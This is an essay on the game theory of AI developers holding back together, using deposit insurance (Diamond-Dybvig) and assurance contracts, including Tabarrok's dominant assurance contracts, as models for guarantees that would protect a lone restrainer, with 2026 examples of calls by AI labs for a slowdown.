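# Insuring those who hold back: deposit insurance, assurance contracts and backstops for AI restraint

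## Why is it risky to hold back alone?

A company or state developing advanced AI can want the whole field to slow down, and be ready to slow down if its rivals do, yet still go on at full speed. If it slowed down alone, it would lose money and influence, and it might not be much safer if its rivals carried on. Economists see the same pattern elsewhere. Depositors who would happily leave their savings in a sound bank rush to withdraw them once they expect everyone else to, and donors hold off paying for a project that may never raise enough to start. The standard remedy for bank runs is deposit insurance, which promises depositors their money back, up to a limit, whatever the others do. For the donors' problem, it is an assurance contract, which binds its signers only if enough parties sign. Both might also help with AI, and how much depends on what the hesitating party fears.

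Restraint here means slowing or stopping the development of more capable AI, and racing means continuing at full speed. A lone restrainer is a party that restrains while its rivals race.

In 2026 several AI companies put themselves in this position. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. He left limits on the rate of progress to coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then among governments. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. The signatories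 acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone. On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked for limits that would apply to everyone. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article, reports that there had been no new laws or real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

Every week that a company holds back, rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue. The company had also committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers,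 which it owes however business goes. A developer with similar finances that skipped a generation of models would put most of its income at risk while its bills stayed the same. In the same filing, Anthropic warned investors that its safety precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals.

### The game

A simple game shows how the fear works. Two developers (or two states) each choose once between restraint and racing, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the payoff to the party choosing the row, and the other party faces the same table.

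| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 7 | 4 |

The payoffs are illustrative numbers that nobody has measured, and they have no unit. The argument depends mostly on their ranking. Joint restraint is best, followed by racing against someone who holds back alone (the racer wins the market but still runs the risks of hurried development), then joint racing, and finally holding back alone. The exact thresholds below also depend on the sizes of the gaps between payoffs.

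An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. This game has two equilibria in which neither party randomises. In one, both restrain and each gets 10, while a party that switched to racing would get 7. In the other, both race and each gets 4, while a party that switched to restraint would get 0. Either outcome therefore persists once reached, although both parties would prefer joint restraint. Neither choice is a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other party does, because each party does best by matching the other's choice.

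Everything then turns on what each side expects. Let *p* be the probability that the other side restrains. Restraint pays 10*p* on average, since it earns nothing if the other side races. Racing pays 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Restraint is at least as good when

10*p* ≥ 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 7*p* ≥ 4, or *p* ≥ 4/7.

The result, 4/7 or about 57%, is the critical belief, the lowest probability of the other side's restraint at which restraining is one's own best choice. A party that restrains when the other races loses 4 compared with racing, and a party that races when the other restrains loses 3 compared with restraining. The critical belief is the first loss divided by the sum of the two. If racing against a lone restrainer had a payoff of 9 instead of 7, the second loss would shrink to 1 and the critical belief would rise to 4/5, so a developer would want to be 80% confident that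 its rival would restrain before it slowed down.

A party that has no idea what the other will choose can treat restraint and racing as equally likely. Its expected payoff is then 5 from restraint and 5.5 from racing, so racing is slightly better, even though joint restraint pays each side two and a half times as much as joint racing. Game theorists call joint racing the risk-dominant equilibrium here because racing is the better choice at even odds.

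The rival makes the same calculation, which adds to the risk. Suppose developer A is quite sure that developer B would like joint restraint, but suspects that B gives A only a 50% chance of restraining. Then A should expect B to race, and should race too. Two developers that both want joint restraint can therefore end up racing because each doubts that the other trusts it to restrain. Saying "we will slow down if you do" may not help much. A developer that plans to race gets 7 if the other restrains and 4 if it doesn't, so it has a reason to make the same announcement.

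### Which game are AI developers in?

Economists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing against a lone restrainer would have a higher payoff (say, 12) than joint restraint, so racing would be the dominant strategy and joint racing the only equilibrium. Reassurance would not help there, because a party certain of its rival's restraint would race anyway.

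The distinction goes back to Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, a paper on how much a society ought to save. Hammond (2008) describes both of Sen's games in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*. The "isolation paradox" is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. The "assurance problem" differs only in that a player does best to cooperate if all the others cooperate, and not otherwise. Hammond remarks that a utilitarian should want to turn any isolation paradox into an assurance problem. That would be real progress, but everyone racing would still be an equilibrium, so somebody would still have to assure each player that the others will hold back.

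Sen's "all the others" condition is demanding. Suppose a developer has five rivals, the payoffs are the same as above, and a single racer is enough to spoil joint restraint. The developer needs a 4/7 chance that all five restrain. If the rivals decide independently and are equally reliable, each must restrain with a probability of about 89%. Rivals do watch each other, so the required probability could be higher or lower, but a developer still seems to need much more trust in each rival when there are many than when there is only one.

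Axios called the labs' position a classic prisoner's dilemma. It wrote that everyone may be safer slowing down together, but any lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both games equally well. Which game the labs are in depends on what a lab would do if it knew for certain that its rivals had stopped.

Public statements suggest an assurance game. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage, which amounts to ranking joint restraint first. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators even if no other company did, but would otherwise pace itself only if the whole industry did. A player in an assurance game behaves this way when its confidence that others will hold back is below the threshold,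 though a player in a prisoner's dilemma might talk the same way. According to Ya Libnan, David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, instead explained Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, with rules that large companies can afford and startups cannot.

The answer may also depend on how much restraint is proposed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wanted development to slow down but called stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. A developer with those views could be in an assurance game over a slowdown but a different game over a full stop. The assurance game looks like a reasonable first model for a moderate slowdown among the large American companies. It fails for any party whose temptation, the extra gain from racing while others restrain, is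 large enough to undo joint restraint.

### Holding back for a while

The game has a single round, but real developers can stop and start again, so a company could pause alone for a limited time. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defended a pause of this kind, in which one company stops its capability research, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. Such a company risks losing a few months of ground to its rivals, so its payoff in the table if the others race should be well above 0. The pause may also shift the rivals' beliefs more than an announcement would, since the company gives something up by pausing. Irving also disputed that conditional pauses are simply easier to ask for. They require a company to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

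Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, was blunter than Irving, writing that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who supports a global pause but objects to campaigns that ask companies mainly, or only, to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Mowshowitz's argument is in effect an objection to the 4 that the table assigns to joint racing, which is worth less than that if it is likely to end in catastrophe. If the value is 1, the critical belief falls from 57% to 25%, and if it is 0, restraint is never the worse choice. Much of the disagreement over lone restraint seems to be about this number, and game theory will not settle it for people who estimate the danger differently.

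Anthropic, which had withdrawn an earlier promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind, has since put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, that smaller-scale research continued and made up part of the lost time, and that Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, released four new models between mid-October and 18 November.

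The effect on Anthropic's share price is unclear. The sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches noted in *Same Song, New Ticker* that the shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, but an index inclusion that day makes the rise hard to interpret. An earlier delay seems to have done more damage. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A leader can delay for weeks and still be in front, or nearly so, when it resumes. But if leads last a few months, a year of holding back alone would use up more than the whole lead, so the short delays are weak evidence of whether a company could withstand a long one.

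### Two fears

A party whose confidence is below the critical belief may fear that too few others will join it in holding back, or that someone who does join will cheat and race in secret. Either outcome would leave it with the lone restrainer's 0 in the table, but the two fears call for different remedies.

Suppose a developer thinks its rival has a 70% chance of joining and, if it joins, an 80% chance of keeping its word. A rival that does not join will race. The developer therefore puts the chance of restraint at 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, which is just short of the threshold, so it races. An assurance contract solves this problem because it binds nobody unless the rival signs. If the rival does not sign, the developer races and gets 4 instead of 0. If the rival does sign, the developer only has to consider the 80% chance that the rival keeps its word, which makes restraint clearly the better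 choice.

If the chance that a signer keeps its word falls to 50%, the developer does better to race even when everyone has signed. A contract that only counts signatures does not reduce this second fear, that signers will break their word.

Even in a game where joint restraint is the best outcome for everyone, a signer might cheat because it loses confidence in the others and races to avoid being left alone. Or its payoffs might never have matched those in the table, and it signed because it wanted its rivals to slow down. The two cases look much the same to outsiders.

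Checking makes signers more likely to keep their word, and lets the others respond sooner if one of them cheats. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for making any commitment to pace development verifiable, and pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the firms they oversee. Anthropic's own delay shows why checking is needed. As Tech Trenches pointed out, nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts.

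A guarantee instead changes the payoff. It is a promise to compensate a party that restrained if others raced, so the lone restrainer gets more than 0 and restraint can be the best choice at a lower level of trust. Some checking is still needed, because a guarantor asked to pay for a rival's secret racing must first establish that the rival raced.

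## How does deposit insurance stop a bank run?

Deposit insurance is the best-studied guarantee of this kind, and in the standard theory it can work without the insurer ever paying a claim. Diamond and Dybvig (1983) developed that theory in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* to explain how a run can destroy even a healthy bank. In their model, depositors run for much the same reason that developers race in an assurance game.

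### The model

The model has three dates, numbered 0, 1 and 2. At date 0, everyone has one unit of money and can put it in the same long-term investment. The investment pays back more than the original sum at date 2, but only the original sum if the investor withdraws at date 1. It carries no risk, so a bank that holds it has no bad loans.

At date 0 nobody knows when they will need their money. At date 1 each person finds out privately. Impatient people have a use for money only at date 1. Patient people can wait until date 2, but they can also withdraw at date 1 and keep the cash at home. An insurer can't sell cover against needing money early, because nobody else can check which type a person is and so everyone would claim.

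A bank gets round this by offering deposits. A depositor can withdraw a fixed sum at date 1, slightly more than they put in, or wait and share what is left at date 2. At date 1 the bank pays people in full, in order of arrival, until it has nothing left. Diamond and Dybvig call this rule the sequential service constraint. A depositor's payment can depend on their place in the queue, but not on how many people are behind them.

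### An example with 100 depositors

*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) gives an example in which 100 people deposit $1 each. Each dollar invested is worth $1 at date 1 and $2 at date 2, and 25 of the depositors will turn out to need their money early. The bank promises each depositor $1.28 at date 1 or about $1.81 at date 2.

People who held the investment themselves would get $1 or $2, for an average of $1.75, while the bank would pay them an average of $1.68. They still prefer the bank if they dislike the risk of getting only $1 enough. Diamond measures a person's satisfaction as 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the amount they can spend. By this measure, the deposit averages 0.391 and the investment 0.375.

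The bank can keep its promise if only the 25 impatient depositors withdraw. It pays them $32 in total and leaves $68 invested, which grows to $136, or $1.81 for each of the other 75. This outcome is one equilibrium, because a patient depositor who expects it will wait for $1.81 rather than withdraw early for $1.28.

Let *f* be the fraction of all depositors who withdraw at date 1. Each person who waits receives 2(1 − 1.28*f*)/(1 − *f*), which falls quickly as *f* rises.

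| Withdrawals at date 1 | Payout for withdrawing | Payout for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $1.28 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $1.28 | $1.63 |
| 56 | $1.28 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $1.28 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $1.28 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | $1.28 for the first 78 in the queue | nothing |

A patient depositor does better by running when

2(1 − 1.28*f*)/(1 − *f*) < 1.28, which simplifies to 0.72 < 1.28*f*, or *f* > 0.5625.

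The tipping point is therefore about 56% of all depositors. The 25 impatient people withdraw in any case, so it takes about 31 of the 75 patient ones to reach it. Put the other way round, a patient depositor should wait only if they expect at least 58% or so of the patient depositors to do the same. This share does a similar job to the critical belief in the game between two developers. (The critical belief there was 57%, but the closeness of the two numbers is a coincidence.)

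If everyone expects everyone else to withdraw, the bank faces claims of $128 with only $100 to pay them. It pays 78 people in full and has 16 cents left for the next. Anyone who waited would get nothing, so joining the queue is the best choice. The run is therefore a second equilibrium. The run leaves depositors with $1 each on average, while a patient person who had never used the bank would have had $2.

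A run can happen even if nothing is wrong with the bank. Diamond gives the example of a newspaper story that many readers know is false. They may withdraw anyway, because they expect others to act on it. He also suggests that banks have good reason to build large lobbies, since people who see a queue in the street may conclude that a run has started. But a run needs some signal that nearly everyone sees and expects others to see. Small doubts are not enough, because a patient depositor who expects 27 withdrawals instead of 25 still does better to wait.

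### Why not just stop withdrawals?

Long before deposit insurance, banks stopped runs by suspending withdrawals. Suppose the bank in the example announces that it will pay only the first 25 people at date 1. Patient depositors then get $1.81 at date 2 however long the queue is, so they have no reason to join it. If depositors believe the announcement, the bank never has to turn anyone away.

This works perfectly only if the bank knows how many people really need their money early. The bank has some room for error, because any limit up to 56 withdrawals still leaves those who wait better off. But suppose 70 people might need their money in a bad year. A limit of 56 would leave 14 of them with nothing when they need it, and a higher limit would give patient depositors a reason to run again. The bank can't tell who really needs the money, so it can't limit withdrawals to those people.

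Diamond and Dybvig prove more generally that when the number of people who need their money early is random, no contract that pays people in order of arrival can share the money in the best possible way. The right payment depends on the total number of withdrawals, and the bank has to pay the first customers before it knows that total.

In later models, suspension can be the least bad response to heavy withdrawals, but it does not reliably prevent them. Wallace (1990), in *A Banking Model in Which Partial Suspension Is Best*, modeled a bank whose depositors' early needs vary. The best available arrangement sometimes pays latecomers less than those who withdrew earlier, as banks did in the panic of 1907. Peck and Shell (2003), in *Equilibrium Bank Runs*, let the bank choose the best contract from a broad class that includes full and partial suspension. In some of their examples, a run was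 still an equilibrium.

### What the insurance changes

Once the bank's promises are insured, a patient depositor in the example gets $1.81 by waiting and $1.28 by withdrawing, whatever the others do, so waiting is a dominant strategy. Only the 25 impatient people withdraw. The bank pays them out of its own assets, and the insurer pays nothing.

The insurer still has to be able to cover a full run, even though the insurance prevents one. If all 100 people withdrew $1.28, the bank would be $28 short. Diamond and Dybvig have the government raise the money by taxing people who withdraw at date 1, at a rate that depends on how many withdraw. If everyone withdrew, the tax would take 28 cents from each person and leave them with $1. With Diamond's numbers, if 50 people withdrew, each would keep about $1.17 after the tax, and each person who waited would get about $1.66. The tax makes withdrawing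 less attractive as the run grows, so waiting is always better.

When the bank knows how many depositors will need their money early, the government never collects this tax. Diamond and Dybvig point out that even a very clumsy tax would work, as long as the government could really impose it. When that number varies, the government has to collect taxes in ordinary times to adjust the payments, so the insurance is no longer free.

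The guarantor must be able to pay the largest possible claim. A government can raise taxes after a run, but a private insurer must hold reserves, which in the example would be $28 for every $100 of deposits. A bank's shareholders could supply these reserves. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, cites the economist Kevin Dowd in its critique of the model. Dowd showed that depositors have no reason to run if shareholders put in enough capital to cover the gap between what the bank owes at date 1 and what its assets would sell for. Whoever provides this money must put it up in advance and accept a lower return on it.

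The guarantor also has to commit before trouble starts. The US Federal Reserve could have lent freely to struggling banks in the early 1930s, but lending was at its discretion and it lent little. Diamond and Dybvig argue that doubts about a central bank's willingness to lend can start a run, whereas deposit insurance is a binding commitment. This insurance can create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss, and Diamond and Dybvig expected that governments would need to regulate insured banks.

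### Wallace's objection

The government sets the tax in this scheme according to the total number of withdrawals. The bank can't adjust its payments to that total, because it pays people as they arrive. Wallace (1987), in *Communication Barriers in the Diamond-Dybvig Model*, concluded that what Diamond and Dybvig call deposit insurance would be infeasible if the government faced the same constraint as the bank. Wallace (1988) returned to the question in *Another Attempt to Explain an Illiquid Banking System*.

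Wallace illustrated the point with people on a camping trip who come for late-night snacks at different times. *Government Deposit Insurance and the Diamond-Dybvig Model* (McCulloch and Yu, 1998) restates the example in terms of banking. Suppose people learn one after another that they need their money, and each must spend it immediately. By the time the government has counted the withdrawals and worked out the tax, the early withdrawers have spent everything, so there is nothing left to collect.

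The government's scheme works if there is time to count withdrawals before anyone spends the money, but then the bank could wait for the count too. McCulloch and Yu propose a contract that pays each withdrawer $1 at once and a bonus later, when the bank knows the total. With Diamond's numbers, the bonus would be 28 cents if 25 depositors withdrew, about 17 cents if 50 did, and nothing if everyone did. Depositors would get the same amounts as under the government's scheme, without government involvement.

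This is a serious problem for Diamond and Dybvig's claim that a government can improve on any private contract, but it seems less damaging to the practical case for insurance. In the model, everyone keeps all their money in a single bank, so the government can tax only that bank's depositors. A real insurer can draw on money from outside the troubled bank. An insurer without outside money needs some way to recover the runners' gains before those gains are gone.

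### Has insurance stopped runs in practice?

American bank failures fell abruptly when federal insurance began. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) started covering deposits of up to $2,500 on 1 January 1934. By its count, nine banks failed that year, after more than 9,000 had failed in the previous four years. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because the nine were all insured banks according to the official timeline *The 1930's*, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

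It is harder to say how much of the fall was due to insurance. Thousands of weak banks had already gone, and officials had spent the last months of 1933 examining nearly 8,000 state-chartered banks. The FDIC's history also describes surviving banks that kept their assets easy to sell, and new laws that restrained competition between banks. The Banking Act of 1933 banned interest on current accounts at many banks and required investment banking to be separated from ordinary lending. Any of these changes could have reduced failures even without insurance.

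There is also disagreement about what depositors feared. The Cato Institute's critique cites the historian Barry Wigmore, who argued that the panic of early 1933 was a run on the dollar. On his account, people expected the incoming president, Franklin Roosevelt, to devalue the currency, so they withdrew money from banks they thought were sound in order to get gold. Deposit insurance would not have calmed that fear. The critique adds that Canada, among other countries, got through the 1930s without a banking panic, and objects that a theory in which panics strike at random fits any country's record, with or without panics. The American record is therefore consistent with the theory, but it can't show how much deposit insurance did to prevent runs.

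Laboratory experiments can hold the other conditions fixed. In Madiès (2006), *An experimental exploration of self-fulfilling banking panics*, participants played depositors under different levels of cover. Runs in which everyone withdrew were rare, but serious losses of confidence were common and hard to reverse. Only full cover prevented panics effectively. Covering 75% of deposits did not, and runs were more severe when cover fell to 25%. Apparently, a small uninsured loss can keep people running, although in theory the cover needed depends on the payoffs.

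Doubts about whether the insurer can pay also matter. In *Experimental evidence on bank runs under partial deposit insurance*, Peia and Vranceanu (2017) tested a fund too small to cover all deposits, so each person's protection depended on how many others ran. Runs were frequent, and more so when participants had only vague information about the fund's size. Raising the maximum cover also made runs more likely, perhaps because a fund that pays each claimant more runs out sooner. Under this kind of insurance, depositors still have to guess what others will do, which is the problem insurance was meant to remove.

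In *On the effects of deposit insurance and observability on bank runs*, Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-Garcia (2012) put three depositors in a queue and compared three levels of insurance. More generous insurance reduced runs when depositors could not see one another's decisions, but not necessarily when they could. The researchers suggest that seeing others' decisions can partly replace insurance, presumably because a depositor who sees someone else wait has less reason to fear a run.

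Letting depositors see each other's choices can also do harm. In a later experiment, *Panic bank runs* (2018), Kiss and colleagues found that people withdrew after seeing others withdraw, even when in theory they should have kept their money in the bank. A guarantee that makes waiting the best choice in theory may therefore not persuade everyone to wait, at least once they can see a run.

Protection for depositors can take forms other than a full refund. In *Preventing (panic) bank runs*, Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-Garcia let depositors in an experiment move their money into a priority account, which earned less but paid out even if there was a run. For a patient depositor, the account was always better than withdrawing, and since everyone could work this out, nobody should have run. The option did reduce runs. A safe account with a lower return may cost less to offer than full compensation,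 and it still gives nervous depositors a better choice than withdrawing.

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows what can happen when insurance does not cover most of a bank's deposits. The bank served technology companies and their investors. Federal insurance covered up to $250,000 per depositor, and more than 90% of the bank's deposits were above or outside that limit. On 9 March customers tried to withdraw about $42 billion, roughly a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed it the next day. Two days later the US government promised to cover every deposit in full. Diamond and Dybvig had noted forty years earlier that American deposits above the insured amount were still vulnerable to runs.

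Unlike the healthy bank in the model, Silicon Valley Bank had made large losses on long-term bonds as interest rates rose, so its customers had real reasons to worry. Full insurance would have left them little reason to rush to withdraw their money, but someone would still have had to pay for the losses. A guarantee can therefore be expensive when a bank has real losses, even though it costs nothing when fear is the only problem.

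### From deposits to restraint

In the race between AI developers, waiting corresponds to restraint and withdrawing corresponds to racing. The other parts of the model have counterparts too.

| In the bank | In the race |
|---|---|
| A patient depositor waits | A developer restrains |
| A patient depositor withdraws | A developer races out of fear that others will |
| An impatient depositor withdraws | A developer races whatever the others do |
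| Everyone runs | Everyone races |
| The bank suspends withdrawals | An authority stops developers from racing |
| The insurer protects those who wait | A guarantor compensates a lone restrainer |
| The government taxes those who withdraw | An authority charges those who race |

The comparison works because the payoffs are ranked in the same order. A patient depositor gets $1.81 if all patient depositors wait, but only $1.28 by withdrawing while the others wait. Similarly, a developer in the assurance game got 10 from joint restraint and 7 from racing against someone who held back. Neither wants to defect if they trust the others to cooperate. Insurance doesn't stop impatient depositors from withdrawing, and it wouldn't stop a developer who is strongly tempted to race. A bank can plan for 25 impatient depositors, but even one such developer might be enough to end a slowdown.

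Suppose a guarantee raised the payoff for restraining alone in that game from 0 to 5. Restraint would then bring a developer 10 if its rival restrained and 5 if its rival raced, while racing would still bring 7 and 4. Restraint would be better in both cases. If both developers trusted the guarantee and reasoned this way, both would restrain and the guarantor would pay nothing.

Like a deposit insurer, the guarantor would have to be able to pay if the race went ahead, and to make a binding commitment to do so before anyone chose whether to race. Deciding when to pay would be harder than in banking, because the guarantor would have to detect secret racing, whereas a bank knows who has withdrawn.

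Suspending withdrawals is harder to apply to AI. An authority that could stop developers from racing would not need to reassure them, but it would have to decide which projects had good reason to continue, and developers would have a strong incentive to claim that theirs did. A bank that suspends withdrawals has the same difficulty distinguishing depositors who need their money from those who are panicking.

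A charge on developers that race could help fund the guarantee and discourage racing, much as the tax on withdrawals does in the model. Wallace's objection applies here too. If a developer could turn its lead into a market position or a military advantage before the authority established that it had raced, there might be little left to collect, or nobody able to collect it. The guarantor would then need another source of money, or the authority would have to collect the charge while it could still make the racer pay.

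## How do assurance contracts protect early signers?

Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use assurance contracts. They collect donors' pledges only if the total reaches the campaign's target, so early donors never pay for a campaign that falls short. A conditional gift that helped found the international nuclear fuel bank worked the same way, and a proposed pledge among AI researchers would too.

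Economists have mostly studied these contracts as a way to fund public goods, which people can enjoy whether or not they helped pay for them. Restraint is similar because if a slower race is safer, it is safer for everyone, including developers that never slowed down.

### An $800 example

*Making Markets Work Better*, a Cato Unbound essay by the economist Alexander Tabarrok, describes a good that costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. If each person pays $80, each gains $20. But anyone who pays $80 into an ordinary collection loses the money if the others don't pay.

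Under an ordinary assurance contract, each person instead agrees to pay $80 only if all ten sign. Someone who signs gains $20 if the other nine also sign, and otherwise neither gains nor loses anything. Someone who refuses gets nothing in either case, because the good needs all ten payments. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, and the first person to sign takes no more risk than the last.

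Under the same contract, neither developer in the two-developer game has to be 57% confident that its rival will hold back before it commits. The contract could even help in a prisoner's dilemma, where a developer that races while its rival holds back might get a payoff of 12. A developer can't get that payoff by refusing to sign, because its refusal releases its rival from restraint. It can only choose between joint restraint and joint racing. Both results assume that signers keep their word once the contract binds them, which is a much stronger assumption for restraint than for an $80 payment.

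### Why might nobody sign?

Signing is safe in the example, but nobody signing is still an equilibrium. If everyone else refuses, one signature changes nothing, so nobody gains by signing. The same is true of any outcome with at least two refusals. Among ten people, there are 1,013 such equilibria and only one in which they get the good.

In *Provision of Public Goods*, Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) studied this problem by letting people contribute any amount, with a refund if the total fell short. *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions* (Cadsby and Maynes, 1999) explains that contributing nothing remains an equilibrium with refunds, but a weak one, since nobody would lose anything by offering a little. Bagnoli and Lipman showed that the bad equilibria disappear if people rule out choices that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, and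 allow for a small chance that others make mistakes.

That argument is reasonable if signing is free. But suppose it takes $1 worth of time and trouble. A person then signs only if the chance that all nine others sign is above 5%, since a 5% chance of gaining $20 is worth $1. If the others decide independently, each must have about a 72% chance of signing to reach that threshold. Someone who expects others to refuse therefore has a good reason to refuse too, which can make the expectation come true.

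For an AI developer, signing could mean legal fees, worried investors or a public admission that it is able to slow down. If these drawbacks lowered its payoff by 0.6 in the two-developer game, while success raised it by 6, from 4 to 10, the developer would need at least a 10% chance that its rival would sign. That is far below 57%, but both developers could still wait for each other.

### Adding a bonus

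*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) proposed paying signers if the contract fails. In the ten-person example, the organiser promises each signer $5 if fewer than ten people sign, which turns the ordinary contract into a dominant assurance contract.

| What the other nine do | Gain from signing | Gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| All nine sign | $20 | $0 |
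| At least one refuses | $5 | $0 |

Signing is now strictly better in both rows, so it is a dominant strategy. Even a person who expects the contract to fail has a reason to sign, because they would receive the $5 bonus. If everyone reasons this way, all ten sign, the group gets the good, and the organiser pays no bonuses. Tabarrok compared this to Diamond and Dybvig's deposit insurance.

The organiser must still be able to pay. The largest possible bill is $45, if nine people sign and one refuses. Tabarrok assumed that the signers could enforce the contract in court, as the winner of a lottery can. If they doubted they would be paid, the bonus would give them much less reason to sign.

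In Tabarrok's general model, the organiser chooses the bonus, the price and the number of signatures required. If everyone values the good equally and the organiser knows that value, the most profitable contract requires everyone to sign and sets the price just below what the good is worth to each person. In the example, the organiser would charge each person almost $100 and earn nearly $200 in profit. Whenever the good is worth more in total than it costs, some organiser can profit from providing it. Competition between organisers would push the price down towards $80, so the signers would keep the gains.

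The bonus can be very small in this model, as long as it exceeds the cost of signing. A large bonus could tempt the group to make the contract fail on purpose. If all ten people sign, the group gains $200 in total. But if the bonus were $30 and one member agreed to refuse, the other nine would collect $270 for the group to share. In this example, the group would gain more from collusion once the bonus exceeds about $22.

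### If eight signatures are enough

Requiring everyone to sign gives each person a veto, so an organiser might prefer to go ahead with eight signatures out of ten, in case a couple of people are unreachable or stubborn. Suppose the good now costs $640, so that eight signers would still pay $80 each, and the contract still pays signers $5 if it fails.

| How many of the other nine sign | Gain from signing | Gain from refusing |
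|---|---|---|
| Six or fewer | $5 | $0 |
| Seven | $20 | $0 |
| Eight or nine | $20 | $100 |

Free-riding returns in the last row. Anyone who expects eight others to sign would rather refuse and get the $100 good without paying, so signing is no longer a dominant strategy.

Tabarrok proved that the group still gets the good in every equilibrium where nobody randomises, provided that the good is worth more to each person than the price. In the example, exactly eight of the ten people sign, but the theory does not determine which eight. There are 45 possible groups, and everyone would like to be one of the two people left out.

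If nobody can settle it, each person might sign with the same probability. In that equilibrium, each signs about 62% of the time, and the group reaches eight signatures only about 21% of the time. Without the bonus, the figures would be about 48% and 4%. The bonus still helps, but it no longer comes close to ensuring success.

Tabarrok pointed out that free-riding disappears if the organiser can keep non-signers from using the good, as the owner of a bridge can. Signing is then the dominant strategy, whatever the threshold. Nobody can exclude a developer that refuses to slow down from the safety of a slower race, though signers might be able to withhold other benefits.

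Organisers of an AI agreement would face the same choice. If the contract requires every leading developer to sign, a single company that wants to race can block it. If it requires only most of them, each has a reason to hope that others will sign instead. Leaving one developer out may also do more damage than in the example, because restraint could become much less valuable to the rest if that developer keeps racing.

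### When people value the good differently

So far, everyone has valued the good at $100, and the organiser has known this. Suppose one of the ten values it at $60. Under the original contract, that person would lose $20 if all ten signed, so they refuse if they expect the others to sign. The other nine then collect $5 each, and the organiser loses $45 without producing anything.

Tabarrok also studied the case where each person's valuation is private. The organiser knows only how valuations are distributed, and cannot charge different people different prices. A person signs when

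(value of the good × chance that their signature is decisive) + (bonus × chance that the contract fails anyway) ≥ price × chance that it succeeds with their signature.

The value of the good matters to a person's decision only if their signature determines whether the contract succeeds. Otherwise, they would get the good, or miss out on it, whether or not they signed. The rest of the decision is a bet in which the signer receives the bonus if the contract fails and pays the price if it succeeds.

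If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the group is large, the organiser's best contract requires about half the group to sign, and people sign if they value the good at more than about ½. This contract succeeds about half the time. Its bonus has to be roughly as large as the price, far from the $5 bonus in the ten-person example.

This leaves little money to pay for the good, since the organiser collects the price from signers about half the time and pays them nearly the same amount the other half. Tabarrok's formula gives the organiser's average profit, before the cost of the good, as

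½ × *N*/2 × the chance that exactly *N*/2 people sign,

where *N* is the size of the group. The paper states that this profit grows in proportion to *N*. Jessica Taylor, reworking the same case, found that it grows only with the square root of *N*, because the chance of exactly *N*/2 signatures shrinks as the group grows. That chance is about 0.8/√*N*, which makes the profit about 0.2√*N*.

With 100 people, the good is worth 50 to the group and the organiser makes about 2 on average. With 10,000 people, the good is worth 5,000 and the organiser makes about 20, so the profit grows only tenfold while the value grows a hundredfold. A very large group could badly want something and still be unable to fund it this way.

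The result depends on valuations being spread all the way down to zero. If the organiser knows that everyone values the good at some minimum or more, a price just below it works as in the simple example. When valuations are tightly clustered, a contract that requires everyone to sign can still usually succeed.

*Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) studies a related problem in which group members have private information and must each decide whether to take part at a cost. As the group grows, its chance of success approaches either one or zero, depending on how quickly the fraction of members needed for success falls.

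Taylor's result is therefore more worrying for a petition among thousands of employees or millions of citizens than for a contract among a handful of AI companies, where each company has a good chance that its signature will be the deciding one. But the companies may disagree widely about how much a slowdown is worth, and that can make a contract fail even between two of them.

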